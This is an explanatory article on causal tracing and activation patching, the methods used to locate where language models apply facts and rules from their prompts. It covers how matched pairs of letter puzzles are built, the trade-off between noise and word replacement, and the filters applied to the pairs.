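# Causal tracing of rule-based reasoning in language models with controlled prompt pairs

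## What does it mean to trace a fact or a rule inside a language model?

Causal tracing is a family of experiments for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given answer. A researcher runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, copies a piece of the internal computation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks in terms of their components. Researchers who study rule-based reasoning use it to find where a model applies the facts and rules in its prompt.

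A very small puzzle is enough to show the idea: A is true. If A then B. If C then D. Is B true?

The opening sentence states a fact. The two conditional sentences are rules, each with a condition (after "if") and a conclusion (after "then"). Any solver, human or machine, has to find the rule whose conclusion is B, check its condition against the facts, and draw the conclusion. The solver uses "A is true" as a premise, meaning a fact that satisfies a rule's condition, and the rule about C and D is a distraction.

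*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies a slightly harder version with two rules and three facts, where one rule has an "and" or an "or" in its condition. Before a model can write the first letter of a correct proof, it has to find the rule relevant to the question, then the facts relevant to that rule, and then use those facts to make a choice. Three open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 70% to 86% of their problems. The two smaller models were tested on an easier version where the condition always used "or".

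### Why a right answer is not enough

The answer to the small puzzle is yes, but a model could produce it without any of those steps. It could copy the word "true" from the opening sentence, or answer yes whenever the letter in the question appears at the end of a rule. If the fact were changed to "C is true", a model using the second shortcut would still answer yes, which would be wrong.

Language models can learn shortcuts of this kind. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a small early language model, on hundreds of thousands of fact-and-rule puzzles. They had already shown, by setting the parameters by hand, that a network with BERT's design can solve such puzzles perfectly. The trained model scored at least 95.5% at every reasoning depth on new puzzles generated by the same random procedure as its training data. On puzzles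 generated by a different procedure, with the same logic and vocabulary, its accuracy at six steps of reasoning fell to 57.3%. The model could have used the number of rules as a shortcut. Adding rules can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so in the original data the answer was usually "true" when a puzzle had more than 40 rules.

Accuracy scores can also hide problems in models newer than BERT. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, changed single logical operators in benchmark problems, such as by dropping a "not", and used a solver to work out the correct answer after each edit. Where the correct answer stayed the same, Gemma3-27B's accuracy on one set of English logic problems barely changed, from 81.2% before the edits to 82.1% after one or two. Yet the model's answers switched between right and wrong on 16% of the edited problems after one edit,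 and on 27% after two. Where the edit changed the correct answer, the model still gave the old one in about 28% of cases. That last figure mixes several causes that accuracy alone cannot separate. The model may have seen the published problem in training, missed the edit, or reasoned badly and reached the old answer by accident.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer either. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step story problems, 67.2% of the correctly answered samples contained at least one flaw in the written reasoning. In one example, the written reasoning supported option D, but the model chose A, its leading answer from the start. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) describes a related pattern in which models tend to pick steps that share words with the question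 early in a long problem, then become more goal-directed as they approach the end.

One common way to look inside a language model is to train a small classifier that recovers some property, such as "A is true", from the model's internal states. But Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that the classifier's success shows only a correlation. The model may contain the information without using it. To show that the model uses it, one has to change the internal state and see what happens to the output.

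### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the letter puzzles, each capital letter is one token. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to select the next token.

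Each token position has a running total called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that carries everything one layer passes to a later one and does no processing itself. Because the layers' contributions are added together, a researcher can replace one and leave the others in place.

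A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total. Heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query at the position that receives information, which is roughly a description of what to look for. It also computes a key and a value at every position it can draw on. The key is roughly a label for what is there, and the value is the content to move. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies. In the puzzle, a head at the final token might have a query that matches the key at "A" in "A is true", and so copy that letter to the position where the model must answer.

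Attention heads use information only from the current position and earlier ones, so what the model computes at the words "A is true" cannot depend on the question, which comes later.

The other part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately, without moving information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of the MLP as a memory, in which some weights detect patterns in the residual stream and others add stored content in response. An activation is any intermediate result of the model's computation, such as the output of one head at one token or the residual stream after a given layer.

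A few-shot prompt places solved examples before the actual problem so that the model can pick up the task and the format. Hong and colleagues used four or six examples, each with a short proof. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so each step can use the text of earlier conclusions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) breaks each step into separate choices of which premise to take, whether to take another, and which rule to apply.

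### One experiment in three runs

The clean prompt is the puzzle as it stands. The corrupted prompt differs by one letter: "C is true. If A then B. If C then D. Is B true?" Nothing now establishes A, so B does not follow. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count a statement as false if the facts and rules cannot prove it, which makes the right answer no. The two prompts form a matched pair, with the same length, rules and question. (Some researchers blur the original word with random noise instead of replacing it.) Suppose the model answers both correctly.

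In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the clean prompt and saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the corrupted prompt and records how strongly it prefers "no" to "yes". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at a chosen place, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

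If the answer shifts towards yes, even though the prompt still contains "C is true", then the copied activation carried information that depended on the changed letter, and the rest of the model used it. If the answer doesn't shift, that head made no difference on its own at that token. The researcher repeats this for other heads and positions, often over thousands of runs. A single patch rarely flips the answer, so researchers usually measure the shift in the logits.

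How informative a patch is depends on its layer and token position. Copying the clean vector at the changed letter before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, so it restores the answer completely and reveals nothing. Patching at successively later layers is more informative. If copying the residual stream at that letter stops restoring the answer above some layer, while copying it at the final token starts to restore it, then attention heads must have moved the information from the letter's position to the final token.

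The prompt pair also limits what the experiment can detect. For example, the model recognises a yes-or-no question in the same way on both prompts, so patching the activations involved replaces them with nearly identical ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that track the language. Similarly, tracing the rule in the puzzle requires changing the rule, for instance to "If E then B", while keeping the fact the same.

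Denoising means copying clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, where they copy corrupted activations into a clean run to see whether the model stops giving the right answer.

### Where the method comes from

The reasoning behind the patched run is older than language models. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considered a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin that also affects the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that comes through the aspirin, Pearl imagined withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. Any change in the patient then comes through the aspirin. In a patching experiment, the corrupted prompt corresponds to withholding the drug, and the clean activation corresponds to the aspirin. Doctors can seldom carry out such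 a test because they cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but researchers can run the same language model on both prompts.

Vig and colleagues brought this approach, causal mediation analysis, to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%. They then kept the "nurse" prompt but set individual neurons or attention heads to their values from the "man" prompt. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

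In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle in Seattle. Their procedure, called causal tracing, added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer, and then restored clean activations one at a time. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, in a middle layer at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points, and the MLPs there seemed to account for most of this effect.

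Later that year Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a task whose answer appears in the prompt. To continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to find the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The researchers substituted random names and traced how one component affects the output through another (path patching). They identified a circuit, which is a set of components, with the information flow among them, that accounts for a behaviour. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. This study is a closer precedent for work on rules than the Space Needle study, because the puzzle also requires the model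 to combine several pieces of its prompt.

"Causal tracing" can mean the specific procedure that adds noise, as it does in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), or any patching of clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term because of this ambiguity. "Activation patching" is a safer name for copying the activations, though papers also call it interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis. Hong et al. and Nguyen et al. replace words instead of adding noise, so only the broader sense of "causal tracing" fits their experiments.

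### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

When the model answers "Seattle" to the prompt about the Space Needle, it draws the answer from its weights, the parameters set during training, because the prompt doesn't mention the city. The prompt itself supplies a fact like "A is true", which may be false in the next prompt. Knowing where a model stores a fact from training is therefore little help in finding where it uses a fact it has just read.

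A fact in the prompt can also conflict with one the model has memorised. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They found some attention heads that promote the city in the prompt and others, called memory heads, that promote the memorised one. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, reversing and shrinking the contribution of a single memory head raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to 88% and cut memorised answers to 4%, but it was harder to make the model favour the memorised answer.

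Such findings may not generalise far. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the behavioural experiments on 31 models. Larger models did rely more on memory overall, but rewording the question could change a single model's share of memorised answers by 80 percentage points or more. Training after the initial phase had no consistent effect. On average, it made Qwen3 models rely more on the prompt and the Ministral-3 Instruct models rely more on memory. The paper also cites earlier work in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles after a slight change in the conflict between prompt and memory.

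Stored knowledge makes it harder to trace how a model uses a rule. Given "Rex is a dog" and "If something is a dog, it barks", a model can answer that Rex barks without using the rule, since it already knows that dogs bark. Replacing the statements with single letters avoids this problem, because no training text settles whether A is true. The model may still answer from some other pattern in the prompt instead of applying the rule.

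## How is a matched pair of prompts made?

The puzzle that begins "A is true" and its counterpart that begins "C is true" are easy to write by hand. Changing one thing while keeping the rest the same is harder in longer puzzles, so researchers usually write a program that generates many pairs and discards those that fail a check.

### What a pair has to satisfy

The two prompts need the same number of tokens because patching copies an activation from a numbered position in one run to the same position in the other. When the corrupted prompt has one extra token near the start, position 12 may hold "If" in one prompt and "A" in the other, and a patch there replaces one word's activation with that of an unrelated word. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that normally discards pairs of unequal length. The library can instead pad the corrupted prompt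 with neutral tokens, but discarding the pair rules out effects that come only from the misalignment.

Two prompts with the same number of words or characters can have different numbers of tokens, because a tokenizer may keep one word whole and split another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses numbers only up to 250 for addition and subtraction, and up to 23 for multiplication, in an arithmetic experiment because large integers split into several tokens.

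Positions also have to match across pairs, because researchers average their results over hundreds or thousands of pairs, and an average for position 12 makes sense only if that position has the same role in every puzzle. Generating every prompt from a single template ensures this. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) call it full alignment in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. In partial alignment, only a few key tokens have fixed roles. For more varied text, Haklay and colleagues label stretches of each sentence by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

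Adding up the scores from all positions would avoid the need for alignment, but it can hide important components. A connection between two components may help the right answer at one position and hurt it at another, so the effects cancel. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, once with a method that allowed such cancelling and once with a method that prevented it. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, compared with only 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different samples of the data.

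The prompts should also differ only in the one feature being studied, because a patch carries over everything that differs between them. If the corrupted puzzle changed both a fact and the question, a head that restored the answer when patched might encode either one.

Prompts for a single task can be changed in several ways, and the choice affects which components are detected. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". With this change, Zhang and Nanda detected one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output and three of the four that steer attention away from the repeated name. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, they detected all three copying heads and none of the other four. They recommend trying several changes where the task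 allows it.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to explore what each component tracks, and changing everything a circuit is supposed to depend on to confirm a finished account of it. Some experiments use much looser pairs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) matches each arithmetic problem with an unrelated one of the same form and token length. Such pairs can show which parts of the model depend on the numbers, but not which number each part uses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark supplies one fixed altered input for each prompt to keep evaluations comparable.

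The change between the two prompts must alter the correct answer, and the researcher must know both answers beforehand. Patching measures how far the output moves from one answer towards the other, so there is nothing to measure if both prompts have the same answer. Rewording the prompt or adding a distracting sentence leaves the answer the same.

A program can work out the answers to logic puzzles. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 pairs of short puzzles. A typical one states whether A and B are true, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks whether C is true. For each puzzle, the program searched for a change to the stated facts that would reverse the answer. It found such a change for 19,808 puzzles. In the other 192, no change to the facts could alter the result, as with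 the expression "A or not A", so the program replaced the expression.

Finally, each answer should be a single token, because the logits at the decision position (the token just before the one under study) cover only the next token. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, for example, the answers 12 and 15 both begin with the token 1, so the logits at that position cannot distinguish them. Single letters avoid this problem, as do "True" and "False" in models that treat each word as one token. Chen and colleagues also kept the letters T and F out of their variable names, presumably because a model could treat them as truth values.

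Seth and colleagues turned most of these requirements into automatic checks that run before the compute-heavy part of an experiment. The checks cover token counts, single-token answers and duplicate pairs. They also test whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the change between prompts shifts its logits.

### Random noise or another word?

Meng and colleagues used random (Gaussian) noise in place of a second prompt. This works on any sentence and doesn't require a substitute of the same length. The alternative is to replace the subject's name with another valid one, for example "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum".

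Zhang and Nanda compared noise and replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts taken from Meng and colleagues' data. The prompts in each pair had the same token length but different answers, and each served in turn as the clean and the corrupted prompt. The researchers patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the original finding that middle layters matter most, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

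However, noise does not always exaggerate. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave results up to four times as concentrated as noise did on addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. Scaling down a result from noise therefore cannot reliably correct it.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, which stops other parts of it from working normally. They tested this on the task with Mary and John. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name directed an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the researchers replaced the repeated name with the other one, these heads attended to the new correct name and otherwise behaved as before. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

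A second test restored the clean output of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. After replacement, this fully recovered the preference for the right answer (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). After noise, it recovered only about half (0.49), which suggests the noise had also disrupted something else. The evidence comes from one small model, and Zhang and Nanda call it tentative.

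The strength of the noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than the noise Meng and colleagues used. They also note that researchers have used this method little in recent years.

Replacement also suits reasoning tasks because changing "A is true" to "C is true" creates a second complete puzzle, whose answer a program can compute. Adding noise to the letter damages the fact without supplying a new one, so the corrupted puzzle has no definite answer of its own. To calculate logit differences for their noisy prompts, Zhang and Nanda had to use the wrong answer from the matching replacement prompt. The main difficulty of replacement is finding a substitute with the same token length, and in letter puzzles another such letter is always available.

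The remaining drawback is that someone has to construct the pairs, a trade-off that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also points out. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement over noise unless no suitable substitute of equal length exists.

### Which tokens to study

The token to study is the answer if the model answers immediately, but there may be dozens of candidates if it writes out its reasoning first. Nguyen and colleagues chose tokens at the points where the model is least certain.

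Their models write each step in a fixed format, for example:

`F(KB['O'], Rule2) => 'U'`

KB stands for knowledge base, the list of letters known to be true so far. The line records that applying Rule 2, "If O then U", to the premise O gives U. Much of the line is punctuation and fixed wording that the model can copy from the solved examples in its prompt.

The researchers counted a token as uncertain when the model gave it a probability below some threshold, and they tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.85. They then grouped the uncertain tokens by their role in the step. The model was least confident in three places:

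- at the first letter inside the brackets, where it selects a premise;
- just after a premise, where it either closes the brackets or adds another premise, as it must for a rule such as "If J, T then B";
- at the number after "Rule", where it selects a rule.

The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, phi-4, and the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The rest of the study traces these three choices.

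Choosing tokens by the model's uncertainty is a practical way to find where several next tokens are plausible, but this method can miss some of the reasoning. Probability may be spread over several premises simply because they would work equally well. The model may also assign high probability to a token that it still has to look up. Once it has written "Rule2", only U can follow as the conclusion, but the model still has to find U in the text of that rule, and choosing by uncertainty leaves this lookup out of the study.

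### Generating the pairs

Nguyen and colleagues wrote a program that combines random letters into facts, such as "O is true", and rules with one or two letters in the condition. The puzzles printed in the paper have 8 to 18 rules and 3 to 6 facts. Many of the rules are not used in the solution.

A solver then works through each puzzle and writes the chain of steps in the format above. This gives the correct token at every decision without using the language model. The program joins several puzzles and their chains into one few-shot prompt, with the puzzle under study at the end.

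Next the program makes the corrupted copy by changing a fact, part of a rule, a premise in a written step, or the order of steps in the examples. In one printed pair, the first step of the clean prompt uses the premise I, which calls for Rule 4, "If I then A". The corrupted prompt replaces I with V, so the correct choice becomes Rule 8, "If V then Q". The causal span, the positions where the two prompts differ, is the single letter in brackets, and the target tokens are 4 and 8.

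The program checks that both prompts have the same structure. If they don't, it rejects the pair and tries a new puzzle, making at most ten times as many attempts as the number of pairs wanted. For each accepted pair, it stores the two prompts, the two target tokens and the positions to patch. The puzzles can vary in length because the researchers average over positions with the same role, such as "just before the rule number".

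If the model wrote its own steps, it might take a different route on each prompt, and the two decisions would no longer fall at the same position. The researchers avoid this with teacher-forcing. They give the model the solver's text up to the decision position, regardless of what it would have written, and then read the logits for the next token. In the example, this lets them compare the logits for 4 and 8 at the same position in both runs.

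When the models write their own steps on these puzzles, they get only roughly 50% to 65% of them right. In the patching experiments, teacher-forcing means that every decision in a clean prompt follows only correct steps. The results therefore show how a model makes its next choice when the previous steps are correct, which may differ from how it proceeds after its own mistake.

### What the filters leave out

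A pair that meets every formal requirement is still useless if the change doesn't affect the model's output. Researchers therefore run the model on both prompts and filter the pairs before patching. The filter they choose determines which kind of behaviour the results apply to.

Nguyen and colleagues compute the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the clean answer token minus its raw score for the corrupted one. They keep a pair if this difference is at least 0.5 higher on the clean prompt than on the corrupted prompt. They set this minimum because they later divide by the gap, and a gap near zero would produce very large scores.

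The threshold is mild. A gap of 0.5 means that the odds of the clean token against the corrupted token are about 1.65 times as high on the clean prompt as on the corrupted one. The model doesn't have to be right on either prompt. It may still prefer the clean token on the corrupted prompt, as long as that preference is sufficiently weaker than on the clean prompt.

This filter removes the puzzles where the changed letter had little effect on the model, including any that the model solves by a shortcut that bypasses the changed fact or rule. The remaining pairs can show where a model uses a fact when it does use it, but not how often it does. The average effect in the filtered sample can therefore be strong even if the model did not use the fact in many of the original puzzles.

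Chen and colleagues apply a stricter test and keep only the pairs that a model answers correctly on both sides. They do this separately for each model, and for two versions of the prompt, one with the facts before the logical expression and one with the expression first. The share of pairs that pass varies widely:

| Model | Facts first | Expression first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 53.9% |
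| Qwen3-14B | 76.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 40.0% |

The filter is strict because a patch has little to restore when a model answers "True" on both prompts. Every pair has one true and one false answer, so a model that always answered "True" would pass none, but one that guessed at random would pass about a quarter. Llama and Mistral pass only 35% to 40%, so lucky guesses could make up a noticeable part of their samples.

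The filter also changes the mix of puzzles. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B correctly answers 99.8% of the clean prompts that test whether the order of "A and B" matters, but only 64.0% of those that contain a contradiction such as "A and not A". The filter therefore removes at least 36% of the contradiction puzzles for this model, and the sample over-represents the kinds of logic it gets right more often.

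Comparisons between models also become harder. When the facts come first, 15,087 pairs remain for Qwen3-8B and 7,022 for Mistral. If patching gives different results for the two models, part of the difference may come from differences in the puzzles. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to successful reasoning and leave open how the models fail.

Other work suggests that failures need their own explanation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) tested several proposed circuits for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small by replacing the activity of everything outside each circuit with an average. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it gets wrong.

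## How does corrupting a fact differ from corrupting a rule?

Replacing "A is true" with "C is true" changes the answer to the small puzzle from yes to no, and so does replacing "If A then B" with "If E then B". The first edit changes the starting fact and keeps the rules. The second keeps the starting fact but changes the rule so that the fact no longer satisfies it. If a patch restores "yes" after the fact edit, the copied activation depends on which fact the prompt states. If a patch restores "yes" after the rule edit, the copied activation depends on what the rule requires.

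Each pair tests only one such dependence. Nguyen and colleagues use five kinds of edit, each aimed at one of the three choices that make up a written step.

### Replacing a fact

The printed example of a fact edit asks whether P is true. It gives six facts (V, S, O, E, L and A) and fifteen rules, all numbered in one list. Rule 10, "If O then P", settles the question immediately, so the solver's first step is:

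`F(KB['O'], Rule10) => 'P'`

The corrupted prompt replaces O with K as a known fact and keeps the rules the same. The running list at the start of the solution changes from V, S, O, E, L, A to V, S, K, E, L, A, and the premise in the brackets changes from O to K. The logit difference compares O with K at the decision position, just before the letter in the brackets.

K is a legitimate premise because the rules include "If K then U" and "If K then R", but it doesn't help prove P. Only "If O then P" leads to P, and nothing in the corrupted puzzle establishes O. This doesn't affect the experiment, which examines only one choice in the solution.

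Besides K, V is a legitimate premise because it satisfies "If V then F" in both prompts, so a model that chose V on the corrupted prompt would be making a valid inference. The logit difference would not capture this because it compares only O and K.

### Changing what a rule requires

The second example has three facts (M, R and L) and asks whether E is true. The solver first derives B from L and T from M, and then begins a third step with B. In the clean prompt, Rule 7 is "If B then E". It needs no other premise, so the correct continuation closes the brackets:

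`F(KB['B'], Rule7) => 'E'`

The corrupted prompt changes two rules. Rule 7 becomes "If O then E", which doesn't help because O is not a known fact. Rule 5 changes from "If P, R then V" to "If B, R then E". B now leads to E only together with R, so the correct continuation is a comma followed by R. The facts, the first two steps and the premise B are the same in both prompts.

Each prompt allows only one correct continuation after B. In the clean prompt, the only rule that combines B with another letter is "If B, J then C", and J is unknown. In the corrupted prompt, no rule has B as its only condition. If the model generated the text freely, it might never reach this point, because it has already derived T, and "If T then E" proves E in both prompts. Teacher-forcing avoids this by supplying the text up to and including B.

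### Moving a rule

A third edit changes which rule number the model should cite. The facts in the printed example are J, D, K, L, P and G, and the solver begins with L.

| | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | If F then R | If L then N |
| Rule 3 | If L then N | If A then N |
| First step | L and Rule 3 give N | L and Rule 2 give N |

The rule that accepts L has moved up one line. Rule 3 no longer applies because A is not among the known facts. The correct rule number changes from 3 to 2, while the premise L and the conclusion N stay the same, so the later steps remain valid in both prompts.

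The puzzles number their rules in order, so a rule's number and its place in the list change together. A patch that restores 3 may carry the number itself, or it may carry the location of the matching rule, which later layers then convert into a number. Numbering the rules out of order would help distinguish these cases.

### Why a rule edit usually takes two changes

Replacing O with K both removes one premise and adds another. The only other change needed is to make the same replacement in the running list of known facts, so that it matches the stated facts.

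Changing the answer by corrupting a rule usually requires two edits, one to disable the rule that gave the old answer and one to enable a rule that gives a new answer. In the example above, if only Rule 3 changed, L would satisfy no rule, and there would be no correct number to write. If only Rule 2 changed, L would satisfy both rules, and the original answer, 3, would still be correct.

The edit that makes R necessary also has to change both Rule 5 and Rule 7. B would have no use if only Rule 7 changed, and the model could still close the brackets as before if only Rule 5 did.

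Rewriting a rule that already has two letters in its condition keeps the prompt the same length. Changing "If B then E" to "If B, R then E" would add a comma and a letter, shifting every later token out of alignment with the clean prompt.

The drawback is that the two prompts differ in more ways, because each of these rule edits changes three letters across two rules. Suppose a researcher patches clean activations only at the tokens of Rule 3, while Rule 2 keeps its corrupted activations. Both places then carry evidence of "If L then N", and the model's scores for 2 and 3 may be close. The patch would recover only part of the clean preference, even if the model relied heavily on the text of Rule 3. Patching both rules together avoids this problem but doesn't show how much each one contributed.

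### The copying problem

In the fact pair, the two candidate answers are the letters that the edit exchanged, so an attention head can score well without using any of the fifteen rules. For example, a head might read the third entry in the list of known facts and raise the score of whatever letter it finds there. It would promote O in the clean run and K in the corrupted run, so copying its clean output into the corrupted run would raise O's score and remove the support for K.

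A model that reasons correctly also has to copy the chosen letter to the decision position, so copying is not in itself a mistake. But the fact pair can't distinguish a head that selects O because a rule requires it from one that would copy any letter in the same place. The pair also doesn't test whether the model would ignore a useless fact, since K satisfies some of the rules too.

The pair with the moved rule largely avoids this problem. The candidate answers, 2 and 3, appear in the same places in both prompts, and the edit changes only letters. A head that copied the changed letters would raise the scores of letters such as L or A, which would not directly favour either number. To rank 3 above 2 on the clean prompt and 2 above 3 on the corrupted one, the model has to match the L in the brackets with the L in a rule's condition, so the score reflects this matching. But the patched head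 might not do the matching itself, and may only pass on a number that earlier heads found.

The pair also doesn't test the match very strictly. L appears as a conclusion in two other rules, "If J then L" and "If W then L", so the model should distinguish conditions from conclusions. But a model that wrongly gave its highest score to 8, the label of the rule "If J then L", could still show the expected shift between 3 and 2.

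When the edit changes what a rule requires, the candidate answers are punctuation marks, and copying the changed letters doesn't help either. A weaker surface cue remains, because the corrupted rule "If B, R then E" has a comma after B. But the rule "If B, J then C" also has one in both prompts, so a model that only looked for a comma after B would tend to add a second premise on the clean prompt too.

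Editing a fact doesn't always give a high score to heads that copy it. Chen and colleagues change truth values, and the answers to their prompts are also "True" or "False". Suppose A is true. The answer to "A and B" is then the value of B, so a head that copied this value would score well. But the answer to "not A or not B" is the opposite of B's value, so the same head would push the model towards the wrong answer.

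Their one-step puzzles use eleven laws of logic. For four of them, including those behind "A and A" and "not not A", the answer is always the value of A. An average over all eleven therefore mixes puzzles that a model can solve by copying that value with puzzles where copying can give the wrong answer. Reporting the results for each law would help show how much copying contributes.

### Changing only the written premise

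The choice of rule depends on the letter in the brackets and the text of the rules. Moving a rule changes the text. Nguyen and colleagues also change the letter alone. In one pair, they replace the premise I with V, which changes the correct rule from 4 to 8. Both letters are known facts in both prompts, and the rules stay the same.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the value of such separate edits with an imaginary model that combines information from "Nobel" and "Peace" to predict "Prize". Replacing one word at a time helps narrow down which component depends on which word. In the letter puzzles, a component that matters only when the premise changes probably carries the selected letter. A component that matters for both edits may lie at or after the point where the model matches the letter to a rule.

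This pair has its own small flaw because V satisfies both Rule 8 ("If V then Q") and Rule 11 ("If V then A"). The corrupted prompt therefore has two correct answers, but the logit difference includes only one of them, 8. If the model shifts its preference from 4 to 11 instead of 8, the measured gap between the prompts will understate how well the model responds to the new premise.

### Reordering the solved examples

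The last of the five edits changes the solved examples that precede the final puzzle and leaves the puzzle itself unchanged. In one example, both versions first derive L from the fact N. The clean version next derives J from L, the newest letter, and then I from the original fact P. The corrupted version swaps these two steps. Both versions end by combining L and I to prove F.

A second example shows the same contrast. After deriving B, the clean version uses B to prove V, while the corrupted version returns to the original fact Q, which also proves V. The clean pattern is depth-first search, which follows one line of inference as far as possible. The corrupted pattern resembles breadth-first search, which uses the facts already available before turning to new conclusions.

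The final puzzle has the same facts, rules and first step in both prompts, and that step derives O from R. A model that follows the clean examples should next choose O, the new letter, while one that follows the corrupted examples should choose I, an original fact. Both choices are valid, since O leads to V and I leads to C. A positive result therefore shows that a component responds to the search order in the examples, but not whether the model applies facts and rules correctly.

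The comparison is biased toward one of the two orders. The question is about V, which O proves immediately, so a model that looks ahead to the question may favor O regardless of the order used in the examples.

This edit tests the choice of premise without the copying problem, because both O and I appear in the final list of known facts in both prompts. Nguyen and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects here than for the other decisions. Copying could explain part of the contrast with the fact edit, or the order of steps in the examples may influence the model less than the facts do.

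### Changing the question, truth values or operator

The puzzles in *A Implies B* require a short proof, and the researchers study its first letter. Suppose that the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and that A is true, B is false and D is true. If the question is about C, the proof starts with A, because A alone makes "A or B" true.

Changing the question from C to E changes the first letter of the proof from A to D, while the facts and rules stay the same. It also changes every step between the question and that letter, including which rule is relevant and which facts the model needs. The edit is therefore useful for a broad search, but a positive result cannot show which step a component contributes to. The researchers use narrower edits to test what each component does.

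They also keep D true in every final puzzle to block a shortcut. If D were false in the example above, A would be the only true fact, and a model could pick it out without using the question to find the relevant rule.

A second edit swaps the order of the rules, placing "D implies E" before "A or B implies C". The answer doesn't change, so the researchers can't measure a shift from one answer to another. Instead, they copy only the attention keys, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, from the swapped prompt into the clean run, and only at the tokens of the two rules.

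The two rules take up ten tokens in either order, including full stops. The ninth token is E in the clean prompt and C in the swapped one. After the patch, the key that matches a query for the rule about C is at the position of E, so a head with that query attends there and copies information about the wrong rule. A positive result here means the patch makes the model worse.

For Gemma-2-9B, the researchers measured the fall in the logit difference between the two rules' answers. For Mistral-7B, they measured the rise in loss, which grows as the model gives the correct token a lower probability. They used 200 puzzles for Mistral instead of their usual 60 because results for some heads varied widely.

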